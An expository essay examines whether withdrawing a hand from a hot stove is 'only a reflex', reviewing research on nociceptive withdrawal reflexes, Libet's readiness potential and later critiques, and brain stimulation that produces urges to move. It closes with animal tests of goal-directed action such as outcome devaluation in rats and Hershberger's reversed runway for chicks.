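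A burst of muscle activity doesn't always move the limb, either. *The relationship between nociceptive brain activity, spinal reflex withdrawal and behaviour* describes an experiment in which newborns received mechanical stimuli of three strengths. The leg visibly withdrew in 56 per cent of trials overall, from 33 per cent with the weakest stimulus to 73 per cent with the strongest.

Most of what physiologists know about the human withdrawal reflex comes from experiments with electric shocks, because the experimenter knows exactly when a shock begins and can repeat it without burning anyone. The results may not apply to touching a hot stove. A shock directly excites many kinds of nerve fibre, including thick fibres that carry touch, whereas heat must first warm the skin and then acts mainly through A-delta and C fibres. Experimenters who use shocks also tend to examine only about the first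 150 to 200 milliseconds after each one, partly to exclude startle and voluntary movement. That is too early for C-fibre signals from the foot to reach the spinal cord.

It is also uncertain which fibres a shock has to excite. An EMG sometimes shows an early burst and a late one. Physiologists traditionally attribute the early burst to harmless touch, carried by thick, fast A-beta fibres, and the late burst to nociceptive signals in A-delta fibres, so many of them discard the early one. Thorell, Ydrefors and colleagues (2023), in *Investigations into an overlooked early component of painful nociceptive withdrawal reflex responses*, re-examined recordings from which they had themselves excluded the early burst, and added some new ones. The participants were 20 women with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, and 20 healthy women. About half of their 382 painful reflexes came before 90 milliseconds,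 and the shocks that produced these hurt just as much as those that produced later ones. This would be hard to explain if the early burst were only a response to touch.

In the 2024 experiment, Thorell and colleagues tried to block the fast fibres while sparing the slower ones. They inflated a pressure cuff around the ankle for up to an hour, which makes the thickest fibres fail first. They waited until participants could no longer tell whether a tuning fork on the sole was vibrating but could still feel cooling. By then the reflex had disappeared in all 22 people. It did not return when the experimenters doubled the current or made each pulse five times as long. Shocks at the original reflex threshold still hurt about as much as before. The muscle lay above the cuff, so the cuff had not simply disabled it. In five people, a cuff on the other leg did not affect the reflex.

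Thorell and colleagues suggest that A-beta nociceptors help to drive the reflex. These are fast fibres that respond to harmful pressure, and researchers have only recently found them in human skin. The evidence is not conclusive, because the cuff presumably disabled some A-delta fibres too. The skin had to get about 7 °C colder than before for participants to notice the cooling. If they are right, the reflex that laboratories usually measure relies on fibres that detect pressure, and a hot surface may well trigger a slower one. The fastest withdrawal also relied on such fibres in the mice that Lezgiyeva and colleagues stimulated with light.

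### Laser heat on the foot

Franz, Heutehaus and colleagues (2023) did use heat in *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes in spinal cord injured humans*. They tested 15 people with spinal cord injuries and 12 without, firing a laser at the sole of the foot, the top of the foot and, in some participants, a spot just below the knee. Each pulse lasted a millisecond and heated a patch of skin five millimetres across. Each series had 60 pulses, several seconds apart. Electrodes recorded activity in the shin muscle and the soleus, a calf muscle that pulls the foot the other way. Three seconds after each pulse, a sound prompted the participant to rate the pain from 0 to 100.

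In the injured group, the muscle responses fell into two clusters. The early ones began about 250 milliseconds after the pulse and the late ones after more than 1,000, which suggests that A-delta fibres triggered the first cluster and C fibres the second. The controls had no early responses at all, and few late ones:

| | Injured group | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| People with any late response | 74% | 28% |
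| Average share of pulses that produced a late response | 16–21% | 2.5–4.3% |
| Average pain rating (0–100) | 2–5 | 14–16 |

The injured group's late responses were also much larger. Franz and colleagues put the difference at about a factor of 100, but the averages they report differ by a factor of 10 to 30.

Six of the injured participants had complete injuries, with no sensation or voluntary movement below the damage, and none of them felt pain from the laser. About three quarters of the injured group responded to it, so at least one or two of these six must have responded. Across the injured group, people who felt more pain did not respond more often. The six are the closest human counterpart to a spinal animal, but not an exact one. Franz and colleagues excluded anyone whose scans showed a break in the cord, so a few fibres may have survived even in a "complete" injury.

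It may be partly true that the spinal cord of an intact person also responds to heat in this way, with the brain usually holding the response back. But these recordings are limited evidence for that, because injury changes a person's cord, as surgery changes a spinal animal's. Participants with more spasticity, a stiffness and jerkiness of the muscles that follows such injuries, responded more often, and Franz and colleagues attribute both the spasticity and the responses to a cord that has become too excitable. The response also differed somewhat from the textbook withdrawal, in which one muscle relaxes while its opponent contracts, as in Sherrington's dogs. The participants' shin and calf muscles contracted together, which would stiffen the ankle more than it would withdraw the foot.

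The results from the controls also do not show that healthy people lack an early reflex to heat. Franz and colleagues chose laser energies that, in their experience, would produce few reflexes in healthy people, to make the two groups as different as possible. The controls rated the pain at around 15 out of 100, much less than a hot stove can cause.

It is also unclear whether the controls' few late responses were reflexes, because nobody systematically asked them whether they had moved on purpose. Franz and colleagues doubt that the movements were deliberate, because the late responses came at about the same time in both groups. This is a weak reason, since a voluntary movement would have to wait for the signal from the same slow fibres. In *Thermal Detection Thresholds of Aδ- and C-Fibre Afferents*, Churyukanov, Plaghki and colleagues (2012) asked nine people to press a button when they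 felt a brief pulse of heat on the back of the hand. When C fibres carried the signal, the presses clustered around 961 milliseconds, so a deliberate twitch of the leg after a second or more would not be unusual.

The two clusters in the injured group are better supported. Franz and colleagues cite an experiment from 1948 in which the heated shaft of a reflex hammer produced the same double response in people with spinal cord injuries. Pressing on the nerve to block the A-delta fibres confirmed that both kinds of fibre contributed.

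### From the fingertip to the cord

Franz and colleagues estimated the signals' speed by comparing responses from two places on the leg. A signal from the sole has further to go than one from below the knee, so the extra distance divided by the extra delay gives the speed. In one participant, the places were 42 centimetres apart and the late response from the sole came 561 milliseconds later, giving a speed of 0.75 metres a second. The late responses gave average speeds of 1.34 metres a second in the injured group and 1.08 in the controls. The early responses gave speeds from 5.2 to 16.7 metres a second.

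On average, early responses to heat below the knee came later than early responses to heat on the sole (278 milliseconds against 187 in the shin muscle), although the signal had less far to travel. This may be because the two averages come from partly different people, and from different kinds of skin and laser energies. The speeds are still plausible. Plaghki, Decruynaere and colleagues (2010), in *The Fine Tuning of Pain Thresholds*, used a different method and arrived at 13 metres a second for A-delta fibres and 0.8 for C fibres.

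Now suppose that a fingertip on a stove is 0.9 metres from the spinal cord, measured along the nerve. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the time that the signal takes to reach the cord:

| Fibre | Speed | Time over 0.9 m |
|---|---|---|
| A-delta, fastest | 16.7 m/s | 54 ms |
| A-delta, slowest | 5.2 m/s | 173 ms |
| C, faster average | about 1.3 m/s | about 0.7 s |
| C, slower average | about 1.1 m/s | about 0.8 s |

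Plaghki and colleagues divide the time before a hand moves away from heat into four parts: the skin warms to the threshold, the signal travels to the central nervous system, the central nervous system processes it, and the resulting command produces a movement. In both a reflex and a voluntary withdrawal, the skin has to warm and signals have to travel up the arm and back to the muscles. A reflex saves only the time that a voluntary withdrawal takes to send the signal from the spinal cord through the brain and back.

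We can estimate how long the detour takes by timing people's reactions. In the 2024 experiment of Thorell and colleagues, the shin muscle responded on average 91 milliseconds after a shock to the sole. Six people who had to press a button as soon as they felt pain from such a shock took 259 milliseconds, about 170 milliseconds longer. The detour may take less time than this, because the button test used weaker shocks, to which people probably react more slowly, and because a finger muscle becomes active some time before the button goes down.

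Churyukanov and colleagues found that, for heat on the hand, presses clustered around 459 milliseconds when A-delta fibres carried the signal. If the signal takes 54 to 173 milliseconds to reach the spinal cord, roughly 290 to 400 remain for the rest of the response, and a reflex could save a large part of that. With C fibres, a person waits most of a second whether or not the brain takes part. *A hybrid sensory feedback system for thermal nociceptive warning and protection* describes a prosthetic hand that saves time in a similar way. Its controller commands the hand to open at 65 °C, before the wearer's muscle signals change.

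Whether the fast or the slow fibres raise the alarm first depends on how quickly the skin heats up. In the experiment by Churyukanov and colleagues, the skin started at about 31.2 °C. People noticed pulses through their C fibres at 39.8 °C and through their A-delta fibres at 46.9 °C, so the slow fibres have the lower threshold and get a head start. Under a steady source of radiant heat, the square of the rise in temperature grows at a constant rate α, as it did on the tails of Pincedé's mice. The head start is therefore

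[(46.9 − 31.2)² − (39.8 − 31.2)²] ÷ α ≈ 172 ÷ α seconds

The presses that relied on C fibres came about half a second later than the others, so the two signals would arrive at the same time if α were about 345. At that rate, the skin would take about 0.7 seconds to reach 46.9 °C. If it reached that temperature sooner, the signal from the fast fibres would arrive first.

This calculation is rough because it uses thresholds for noticing heat, not for pain or withdrawal. Plaghki and colleagues found that the two thresholds for pain are only 2.5 to 3 °C apart, and with a smaller gap the signal from the fast fibres should arrive first even when the skin heats somewhat more slowly. A finger on very hot metal presumably heats fast enough for this, but a hand around a mug that is slowly becoming too hot may not.

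### Pain at two milliamps, reflex at thirteen

Thorell and colleagues also compared the currents that produced a sensation, pain and a reflex. In the 2024 experiment, the median participant felt something at 0.5 milliamps and pain at 2.0, but the muscle did not respond until 13.5. Nobody's reflex threshold was below their pain threshold. The 2023 study also found that a painful reflex took more current than pain alone. The 2024 experiment used a very lenient definition of a reflex, so a strict definition can't explain the gap.

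Thorell and colleagues take this to indicate that the reflex "did not occur before pain was felt". But a threshold is a measure of how strong a stimulus must be to have an effect, not of how soon the effect begins. A shock of 13.5 milliamps is more than strong enough to hurt, but the muscle may still respond before the pain begins.

The timing suggests that the reflex comes before the pain, since the muscle responded well before people pressed the button. However, a button press shows only that pain had already begun, and nobody knows how much earlier. A rating given after the shock is even less informative, because it would be the same whichever came first. Settling the order on a single trial would require timing the start of a conscious experience to within a few tens of milliseconds. So the popular claim that the hand moves before we feel the burn is probably true of fast reflexes, but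 these experiments do not establish it.

It is easier to show that a reflex can occur without pain. In the 2024 experiment, participants rated 9 of 198 reflexes as painless, which Thorell and colleagues tentatively attributed to lapses of attention. In the 2023 study, participants rated 63 of 445 as painless. Nearly all of these came from the healthy women, who rated about a quarter of their reflexes below the mark for "just noticeable pain". Pain can also occur without the reflex, as it did under the ankle cuff.

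### What the brain changes

Experimenters take care to keep participants' thoughts from influencing the reflex. Thorell and colleagues sat behind a partition, triggered the shocks with a silent mouse and varied the intervals, partly so that participants could not suppress the response. They note that other researchers have documented the influence of stress, anticipation, distraction and emotion. Morrison, Perini and Dunham's (2013) review, *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior*, likewise cites experiments in which attention and negative emotion altered how the human spinal cord processes pain.

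A shock to a nerve in the arm makes a person blink, a defensive reflex that is stronger when the hand is close to the face. This blink also depends on what the person expects, unlike the one Descartes described.

None of this yet shows that wanting changes the withdrawal. Someone who is frightened or distracted differs from someone who is calm in many ways besides what they want. Reeves and colleagues cite several experiments in which a painful stimulus elsewhere in the body, such as icy water or a tight cuff on the arm, made the reflex smaller in people who were sitting or lying down. This effect appears to depend on signals from the brain, but it doesn't require the person to want anything.

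Reeves and colleagues tested whether this effect persists in walking. Sixteen healthy people walked on a treadmill and received shocks to the arch of the right foot at five points in the stride. In one condition, a cuff squeezed the left arm, causing pain that averaged 5 out of 10 by the end. The size of the reflex varied with the phase of the stride in every muscle except the hamstring of the shocked leg. In one participant, a muscle at the front of the thigh responded strongly while the leg swung forward but not at all just before it pushed off. The arm pain had almost no effect on the reflex.

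Reeves and colleagues propose that the need to keep balance overrides the effect of pain elsewhere in the body. This makes sense, since a leg that buckles while it carries the body's weight may cause a fall, whereas a swinging leg can bend safely. But sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect of the arm pain, and the shocks were so weak that they bent the knee by only a few degrees.

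Reeves and colleagues mention sensory signals from the limbs and movement programmes in the spinal cord, both of which could adjust the reflex to the stride without any contribution from what the walker wants. This would be a simpler explanation of the variation than a wish to stay upright that controls the reflex. A better test of whether the walker's wishes matter would keep the phase of the stride constant and give the walker a reason to lift the foot or to keep it down.

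Recordings from the arm are better evidence for a fixed response. Eckert and Riley (2013), in *The nociceptive withdrawal reflex does not adapt to joint position change*, gave ten people shocks to the index finger, as strong as each could tolerate, with the arm supported in five positions. Muscles in the arm and shoulder responded after about 80 milliseconds. The timing and size of these responses did not change significantly with elbow or shoulder position, although the force at the wrist differed somewhat in strength and direction between some positions.

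On other days, the same people practised responding deliberately to a mild shock to the finger. They did this 200 times, pushing the arm out on one day and bending it on another. Afterwards, the withdrawal had the same direction and force as before. The only clear changes in timing were delays of six to eight milliseconds, each in one muscle after one kind of practice.

The spinal frogs that Fukson and his colleagues studied aimed their wipes according to where the irritated limb was. It's a little surprising that an intact person's arm is less adaptable, but the tasks were different. A frog has to bring its foot to a particular spot to wipe it, whereas almost any movement back towards the body takes a finger off a stove.

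This result favours the explanation claim up to a point, because 200 attempts to push the arm out did not weaken a reflex that pulls it in. But Eckert and Riley asked their participants to relax when the strong shocks came, not to resist them. The experiment shows that an hour or so of practice doesn't retrain the reflex, but not whether someone determined to keep the arm still could have done so.

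### Holding on

There is much less evidence about people who are trying to hold back withdrawal, like the cook who carries a hot dish to the table. The nearest case that Morrison and colleagues describe involves monkeys. In one task, the monkeys could press a button to end painful heat, but they then lost the reward they were working for. In others, they had to suppress any immediate reaction to the heat while they watched for a change in a light or in the temperature. Nerve cells in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the brain's frontal lobes, became more active when a monkey escaped and less active when it had to hold still. So a primate can put up with painful heat in pursuit of something else, but the experiment doesn't show that the monkeys were restraining a spinal reflex, since the heat may not have been strong enough to trigger one.

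The same may be true of the cook. If heat resembles electricity in this respect, there is a wide range in which a stimulus hurts without producing a reflex. The laser in Franz's experiment was in that range for the controls, who felt mild pain and hardly ever moved. If the dish is too, the cook's spinal cord is not triggering a withdrawal, and whether she keeps hold of the dish depends on her brain. Her intention would then explain her grip without suppressing a reflex.

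With a hotter dish, she would have to overcome a real reflex, which would involve more than bending the elbow. Morrison and colleagues cite experiments in which magnetic pulses to the brain made muscles in the arm and hand twitch. During pain, the twitches became weaker in the hand and slightly stronger in the upper arm, as one would expect if the arm were getting ready to pull back and the hand to let go.

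An experimenter could test the explanation claim here by raising the temperature step by step, telling people on some trials to let go and on others to hold on for a reward, and recording their muscle activity in the first 200 milliseconds. If the instruction changed only what people did half a second later, the claim would still hold for the reflex itself, but the reflex would explain less of what people do when they touch a hot stove.

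### A real hand on a real stove

When someone puts a fingertip on a very hot ring, the skin heats quickly, so A-delta fibres probably carry the first useful signal. It reaches the spinal cord about 50 to 170 milliseconds later, and the arm muscles could respond shortly afterwards. A deliberate response to heat takes about 450 milliseconds, so the hand is probably already moving by the time the person could have decided to move it. The textbook account is most likely right about this first part of the movement.

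The support for it is indirect, however. Franz and colleagues demonstrated early responses to heat only in the legs of people with injured spinal cords. Eckert and Riley recorded early responses in healthy arms, but to shocks. If A-delta fibres carried the signal in those arms, it took at least 54 of the 80 milliseconds to reach the cord, which leaves little time for a trip to the brain and back. If faster A-beta fibres carried it, the signal arrived earlier, and timing alone can't exclude a quick contribution from the brain, though it does exclude a considered decision.

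The brain can influence the rest of the movement. Well before the hand comes to rest, the brain has time to speed the movement up, redirect it away from a pan of boiling water, or send the hand under the cold tap. If the ring is only moderately hot, there may be no reflex at all, and the person takes the hand away because it hurts. Someone who says afterwards that "it was only a reflex" could therefore be right about the first few tenths of a second on a very hot stove, but on a cooler one they could be wrong about the whole movement.

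## Recording and stimulating the brain during voluntary movement

Calling a withdrawal "only a reflex" suggests that intended movements come about in some other way. Descartes believed this because he thought a soul directed them. Physiologists can test part of this contrast by recording from the brain while a person moves without an external prompt. In 1965 Kornhuber and Deecke reported that the voltage at the scalp slowly becomes more negative for a second or more before such a movement, a change they called the *Bereitschaftspotential*, or readiness potential. Intended movements therefore have physical precursors too, but it is harder to say whether wanting to move is one of them.

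### Libet's clock

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, asked whether people become aware of wanting to move before or after the readiness potential begins. They tested six students, but one had readiness potentials so faint that much of her data was unusable, so the results come from five.

Each student watched a spot of light circle a screen once every 2.56 seconds, like a fast second hand on a clock. After the first circuit, the student flexed the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it. In most sessions, the experimenters also asked the students to let the urge appear by itself, without planning. The student then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of "wanting" to move. Electrodes on the forearm showed when the muscle became active.

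The readiness potential is too faint to pick out from a single movement. Libet and colleagues therefore averaged the recordings in series of 40, lined up on the start of the muscle activity, and compared the start of the main build-up with the average time of the reported wish:

| Series of 40 movements | Number of series | Build-up starts before muscle activity | Reported wish before muscle activity | Gap |
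|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some movements planned | 12 | 1,025 ms | 233 ms | about 800 ms |
| None planned, earlier build-up | 20 | 535 ms | 192 ms | 343 ms |
| None planned, later build-up | 5 | 270 ms | 183 ms | 87 ms |

In all 37 series, the build-up began before the average reported wish.

The clock is not very accurate for timing mental events. When the students reported when they had moved, they put it on average 86 milliseconds before the muscle became active, so they can't have been timing the sensation of the movement. They also placed a faint pulse to the skin of the hand 47 milliseconds too early. The average time of the wish varied from 54 milliseconds before muscle activity in one series to 422 in another. Errors of this size could explain the gap in the last row of the table, but probably not the larger gaps. People may be worse at timing wishes than pulses to the skin, but nobody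 can check, because there is no independent record of when a wish begins.

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a spontaneous act unconsciously, but not that consciousness does nothing. The wish to move came 150 to 200 milliseconds before the movement, and students sometimes felt an urge and held back. Libet (1999), in *Do We Have Free Will?*, argued that free will could exist as a power to veto acts that it does not initiate. But a decision to veto presumably has precursors in the brain, so by the same reasoning it might also begin unconsciously.

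### Noise and a threshold

This reasoning depends on the assumption that the averaged build-up begins when the brain begins to initiate the movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offered another explanation. In their model, activity in the motor system fluctuates all the time, and a person moves when it happens to reach a threshold. At each small step of time Δt, the activity x changes by

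Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is a steady push from the general requirement to move at some point in the trial. The leak k makes activity decay, ξ is a fresh random number and c sets the size of the noise. Without noise, x would settle at I/k. The threshold is somewhat higher, so the moment of movement depends largely on chance.

Activity in this model changes gradually, so it is usually already high just before it crosses the threshold. Suppose someone measures a river's level every hour and averages the readings from the days before each flood. The average will rise smoothly towards the top of the bank, even if the river rises and falls at random and nothing special happened when the average began to rise. Lining up brain recordings by when each movement began and averaging them could produce a readiness potential in the same way.

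Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task and chose the values of the push, leak and threshold that best fitted how long people waited before moving. With the same values, the model closely reproduced the average readiness potential of 14 people up to 150 milliseconds before the movement (r² = 0.96). In a second experiment, an unpredictable click sometimes told people to press the button at once. The voltage in the half second before the click was more negative when they responded quickly than when they responded slowly. People could not have been preparing for the click, so this supports the model, although changes in alertness might explain some of the difference.

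On this account, the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is roughly when these participants reported the urge. Libet and colleagues considered a similar model in 1983, but argued that something must still start a bias towards the threshold when the averaged potential begins. If Schurger's model is correct, this argument fails, because the bias has been present since early in the trial and the apparent starting point is a product of averaging. Schurger and colleagues leave open whether the conscious urge helps to cause the movement.

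Researchers still disagree about what the readiness potential is, according to *Probing for intentions* (2025), which reports that the early part of the potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (2025) calls the potential an artefact of averaging and reports that in about a third of single trials the voltage shifts in the positive direction, though the person still moves. But there is also some evidence of a more consistent preparation, since brain recordings become more alike from trial to trial before self-initiated movements than before prompted ones. A leaky accumulator model can reproduce this pattern if one also assumes that the noise decreases before the movement.

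*The performance of mind* (2026) raises a different objection to Libet, which is that the participants had consciously decided to flex a finger before any readiness potential began, and only their awareness of exactly when came late. This seems right, and it fits Schurger's model well, since the participants' agreement to do the task would explain the steady push. It also makes the task a weaker test of whether people act on their intentions, because everyone had formed the intention to flex before the spot started moving.

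Voluntary movement has a mechanism whichever account of the readiness potential is correct, even if its timing is partly random. The mechanism may differ between voluntary movements. A person can deliberately let go of a hot pan about 450 milliseconds after touching it, which is too soon for a half-second build-up that starts after the touch.

### Urges produced by an electrode

Recordings show the order of events, but stimulating the brain can show the effects of changing its activity. For *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991) studied 13 people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons had placed strips of electrodes on the inner surfaces of the patients' brains to prepare for treatment. In the days after the operation, the experimenters passed small currents between neighbouring electrodes while each patient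 named pictures. They focused mainly on the supplementary motor area, a region towards the top of the brain that helps prepare movements.

Stimulation had some effect at 129 of 299 sites, and at 81 of these it made part of the body move. At 15 sites, in only four patients, it produced an urge to move or a feeling that a movement was about to happen. One patient felt a "need to do something with right hand" at 4 milliamps, and at 5 milliamps the hand turned and the arm made a pushing movement. The urge and the movement didn't always match. At another site in the same patient, the weaker current produced an urge to move the right leg inward, but the stronger one rotated the right shoulder. At some sites, a stronger current produced no movement.

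These urges may be rare. In *Probabilistic electrical stimulation mapping of human medial frontal cortex* (2018), Trevisi, Eickhoff and colleagues reviewed 452 stimulations of the inner frontal surface in 38 patients and found only two that caused an urge without movement. They write that they mention the category only "because so much is made of it in the voluntary action literature". The routine clinical tests they reviewed may have missed some urges, since Fried and colleagues had warned that urges are easy to miss because a slightly stronger current may produce a movement instead. Even so, finding only two cases in 452 stimulations makes it risky to base a theory of intention on four patients.

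Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery for brain tumours. According to The Psychologist, they stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, in three patients and the premotor cortex, further forward, in the other four.

Stimulating the right parietal cortex made patients strongly want to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the left parietal cortex made them want to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, they believed they had made these movements, but recordings from their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex moved patients' mouths and limbs, yet they firmly denied having moved.

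The wish to move and the movement can therefore occur separately, at least when an electrode stimulates the brain. The parietal evidence comes from three people, all with tumours. Discover's *found a part of the brain that makes you want to move* notes that the tumour was far from the stimulated area in all but one of the seven patients, so the disease is less likely to explain the effect. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* reports that magnetic pulses over another part of the parietal cortex produced no sensation of movement. This is not a failed replication, because the pulses mostly reached a different area and came in trains of half a second, compared with four seconds in Desmurget's experiment.

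Another experiment is more relevant to the cook who keeps hold of a hot dish. *Investigating the Precise Localization of the Grasping Action in the Mid-Cingulate Cortex* describes patients who, during stimulation of a region deep between the hemispheres, reached for a finger or pen that the examiner held in view. Three managed to stop after the examiner repeatedly told them not to grasp it, though they still felt the urge and said that their "hand wanted to move". The wish to follow an instruction apparently changed what the hand did, even while the current continued. The stimulation did not produce that wish, so the experiment does not show how the wish had its effect.

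### Wegner on conscious will

The psychologist Daniel Wegner concluded from evidence of this kind that conscious intentions and decisions are never among the causes of the corresponding actions, according to Mele (2018) in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*. To explain why we think otherwise, Wegner and Thalia Wheatley proposed that we may perceive a thought as causing an act if the thought comes before the act and is consistent with it, and if no other cause is likely (*The biological function of consciousness*).

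Desmurget's patients show that people can be badly wrong about whether they have moved. People may well be wrong sometimes about why they moved, too, but that doesn't mean they are always wrong. Someone who flips a light switch just as a timer turns on the lamp may wrongly think the switch did it, but the switch may still turn on the lamp on other evenings.

Libet's results do not rule out the reported wish to move as a cause of the movement. According to *Volition and the Brain*, the argument from timing relies on the principle that causes must precede their effects. The wish therefore cannot have caused a readiness potential that had already started, but it came about 200 milliseconds before the movement and could still be one of the movement's causes, just as the fifth domino in a row knocks over the sixth without having started the process.

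To support Wegner, an experimenter would have to show that the movement would have happened in the same way without the conscious intention. Nobody has removed the intention without changing the rest of the brain's activity, and this may be impossible if the intention consists of some of that activity. The conclusion would also have to hold for decisions that people think about, not only for flexing a wrist for no particular reason. Libet and colleagues said that their evidence did not exclude conscious initiation in such cases.

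Wanting need not be conscious, so it could still help explain what people do even if Wegner was right about conscious intentions. The cook could hold on to the dish because she wants to get it to the table, even if her awareness of wanting this comes too late to affect her fingers.

### Intention as a physical cause

Others have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion, that an intention is a physical event in the brain with a location, a duration and effects. National Geographic's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* presented Desmurget's results as evidence that the conscious intention to move emerges from the electrical activity of neurons. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* makes a stronger claim based on Fried's results, that the urge is the early part of a rising wave of activity in the supplementary motor area and that the wave's peak triggers the movement.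 It uses this claim to argue against Wegner's view that the feeling of will is an illusion.

Such a cause is coherent. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* explains that, on causal theories of action, conscious intentions may be reducible to physical states and still help to initiate what we do. Whether a movement with a complete physical cause also needs a mental one is a separate problem. But the stimulation experiments provide weaker evidence for such a cause than they seem to. A single current could produce an urge through one set of connections and a movement through another, without the urge causing the movement. The urge to move a leg followed by a shoulder movement looks more like this than like a weak intention growing into a strong one. In the parietal cases, the wish produced no movement.

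It is also unclear where in the brain the intention is. Stimulating the supplementary motor area, the parietal cortex or the region between the hemispheres can produce something like a wish to move. *Impaired awareness of motor intention in functional neurological disorder* says that researchers still disagree about which region is key to voluntary action, and that people with strokes in the lower parietal cortex report their intention closer to the time of the movement. Because these people can still move voluntarily, this region may matter more for noticing an intention than for having one. *Free will debates* makes a similar objection to Desmurget's results. It also raises the question of whether patients could tell an intention produced by the electrode from one of their own, which nobody tested.

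The electrodes mostly produced urges to make particular movements, with no purpose that the patients could name. The cook's intention is different. She might decide in the kitchen to carry the dish to the table, then stop to let a child pass and change hands on the way, all to get it there. Finding where the brain produces an urge to bend a thumb would not yet tell us where it keeps a plan like hers, or even whether it keeps the plan in any one place.

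## Behavioural tests for wanting and for pain in intact animals

We recognise a purpose like the cook's more from what she does when circumstances change than from any single movement. Psychologists use the same idea to test animals, which can't tell us their plans. They let an animal learn that an action brings a certain outcome, change how much the animal values that outcome, and see whether it still performs the action. The experiments on frogs that wiped off acid, and on spinal cords that learned to hold up a leg, didn't change the value of the outcome. Other experiments test whether an animal that withdraws from harm also feels pain, which needs different evidence.

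### A belief and a desire

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for goal-directed action. The belief criterion requires that the animal acts because it has learned that the action causes the outcome, and the desire criterion that it acts because it values the outcome now. *Actions and Habits* (2018) describes the belief and the desire as combining through "practical inference". For example, a rat wants sucrose and believes that pressing the lever brings sucrose, so it presses the lever.

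It matters that an animal can fail these criteria. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, remark that we are tempted to explain even a sunflower's turning to the light in terms of intentions. They argue that if beliefs and desires are real states inside an animal, we must be able to say when we would stop attributing them. *GOALIATH*, which presents another theory of goal-directed behaviour, objects that the two criteria still include some unnecessary theory. That may be true, but experimenters can use the criteria to decide what to change in an experiment.

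### Pellets that made rats ill

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1981. It is an outcome devaluation test, and it had three stages:

1. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet. They also received a second kind, which arrived whether or not they pressed.
2. With no lever present, the rats ate one of the two foods and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. For some rats this was the food they had earned, and for others it was the free food. After several pairings they ate much less of it.
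3. The rats could press the lever again, but no pellets came.

Rats that had become ill after eating the earned food pressed less than rats that had become ill after eating the free food.

Each detail of the design excludes a simpler explanation. No pellets arrived during the test, so the rats could not have learned to stop pressing by tasting food they now found disgusting. They had become ill when there was no lever to press, so illness could not have weakened the habit of pressing by directly following a press. Both groups had been ill, so a general loss of appetite or a dislike of the box can't explain the difference between them. The groups differed in whether pressing had produced the food that became disgusting. The rats must have combined two facts they had learned separately, that pressing brings this pellet and that this pellet is now bad.

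A rat that goes on pressing is harder to interpret, because the experimenter may have failed to change what the rat wants. Heyes and Dickinson give an example from Dickinson's work with G. R. Dawson. A rat's desire for sugar solution should change when the rat is thirsty instead of hungry, but its behaviour changes only if it has already had a chance to consume the solution and the food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, the rat doesn't know what the solution is worth to it when it is thirsty. An experimenter who overlooked this would wrongly conclude that the rat's behaviour didn't depend on a desire.

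Adams reported in 1982 that the result also depends on how long the rats have trained. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the pellets had made them ill. Rats that had made 500 also developed an aversion to the pellets, but they kept pressing about as much as rats without the aversion because pressing had become a habit.

A well-trained rat presses steadily and pellets arrive steadily, so it no longer experiences getting fewer pellets when it presses less. Dickinson suspected that this, rather than the amount of practice, produces the habit. In support of this, training in which the rate of pressing has little effect on the rate of reward can produce a habit quickly. López, Soto and Bura (2016) acknowledge some dispute about the effect of long training, citing Colwill and Triola, who found that rats' responses still depended on the outcome after extended training.

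A rat's lever press can be an action or a habit, depending on the rat's history. Experimenters can tell which it is only by changing the value of the food, not by watching a single press.

### Chicks that chased their food away

Devaluation tests the desire, and an experimenter can test the belief by changing what the action causes. *An approach through the looking-glass* (Hershberger, 1986) describes a runway built so that a chick that walked towards its food got farther from it.

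Photocells tracked each chick, and a motor moved its food cup in the same direction. For 20 of the 40 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did. When one of these chicks walked towards the cup, the gap grew by the distance it walked, and when it walked away, the gap shrank by that distance. A chick that started 7.6 centimetres from the cup could therefore reach it by walking 7.6 centimetres away from it. For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so they could reach it by walking towards it for twice the original distance. For half of each group only the cup moved, while for the other half a box that made up the chick's whole visible surroundings moved with the cup.

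Each chick had a minute to reach the cup, ten times a day for ten days:

| What moved, and how far | Trials in which the chick reached the food |
|---|---|
| Surroundings and cup, twice as far as the chick | 22% |
| Cup alone, twice as far | 35% |
| Surroundings and cup, half as far | 94% |
| Cup alone, half as far | 99% |

The chicks in the reversed runway ran after the cup, which made it move away, and some ran so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger switched the motor off on the last day, chicks from every group reached the food in at least 96 per cent of trials, so a lack of hunger or weak legs had not caused the earlier failures.

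Hershberger thought this confirmed William Powers's theory that an animal carries out its intentions by negative feedback. On this theory, the chick chooses what it wants to see growing larger, and its legs automatically reduce the difference between that view and the present one. When the feedback is reversed, the same leg movements increase the difference. Heyes and Dickinson used the same experiment to argue against intention. They argued that if the chicks approached the cup because they believed approaching brings food, ten days of contrary evidence should have changed that belief.

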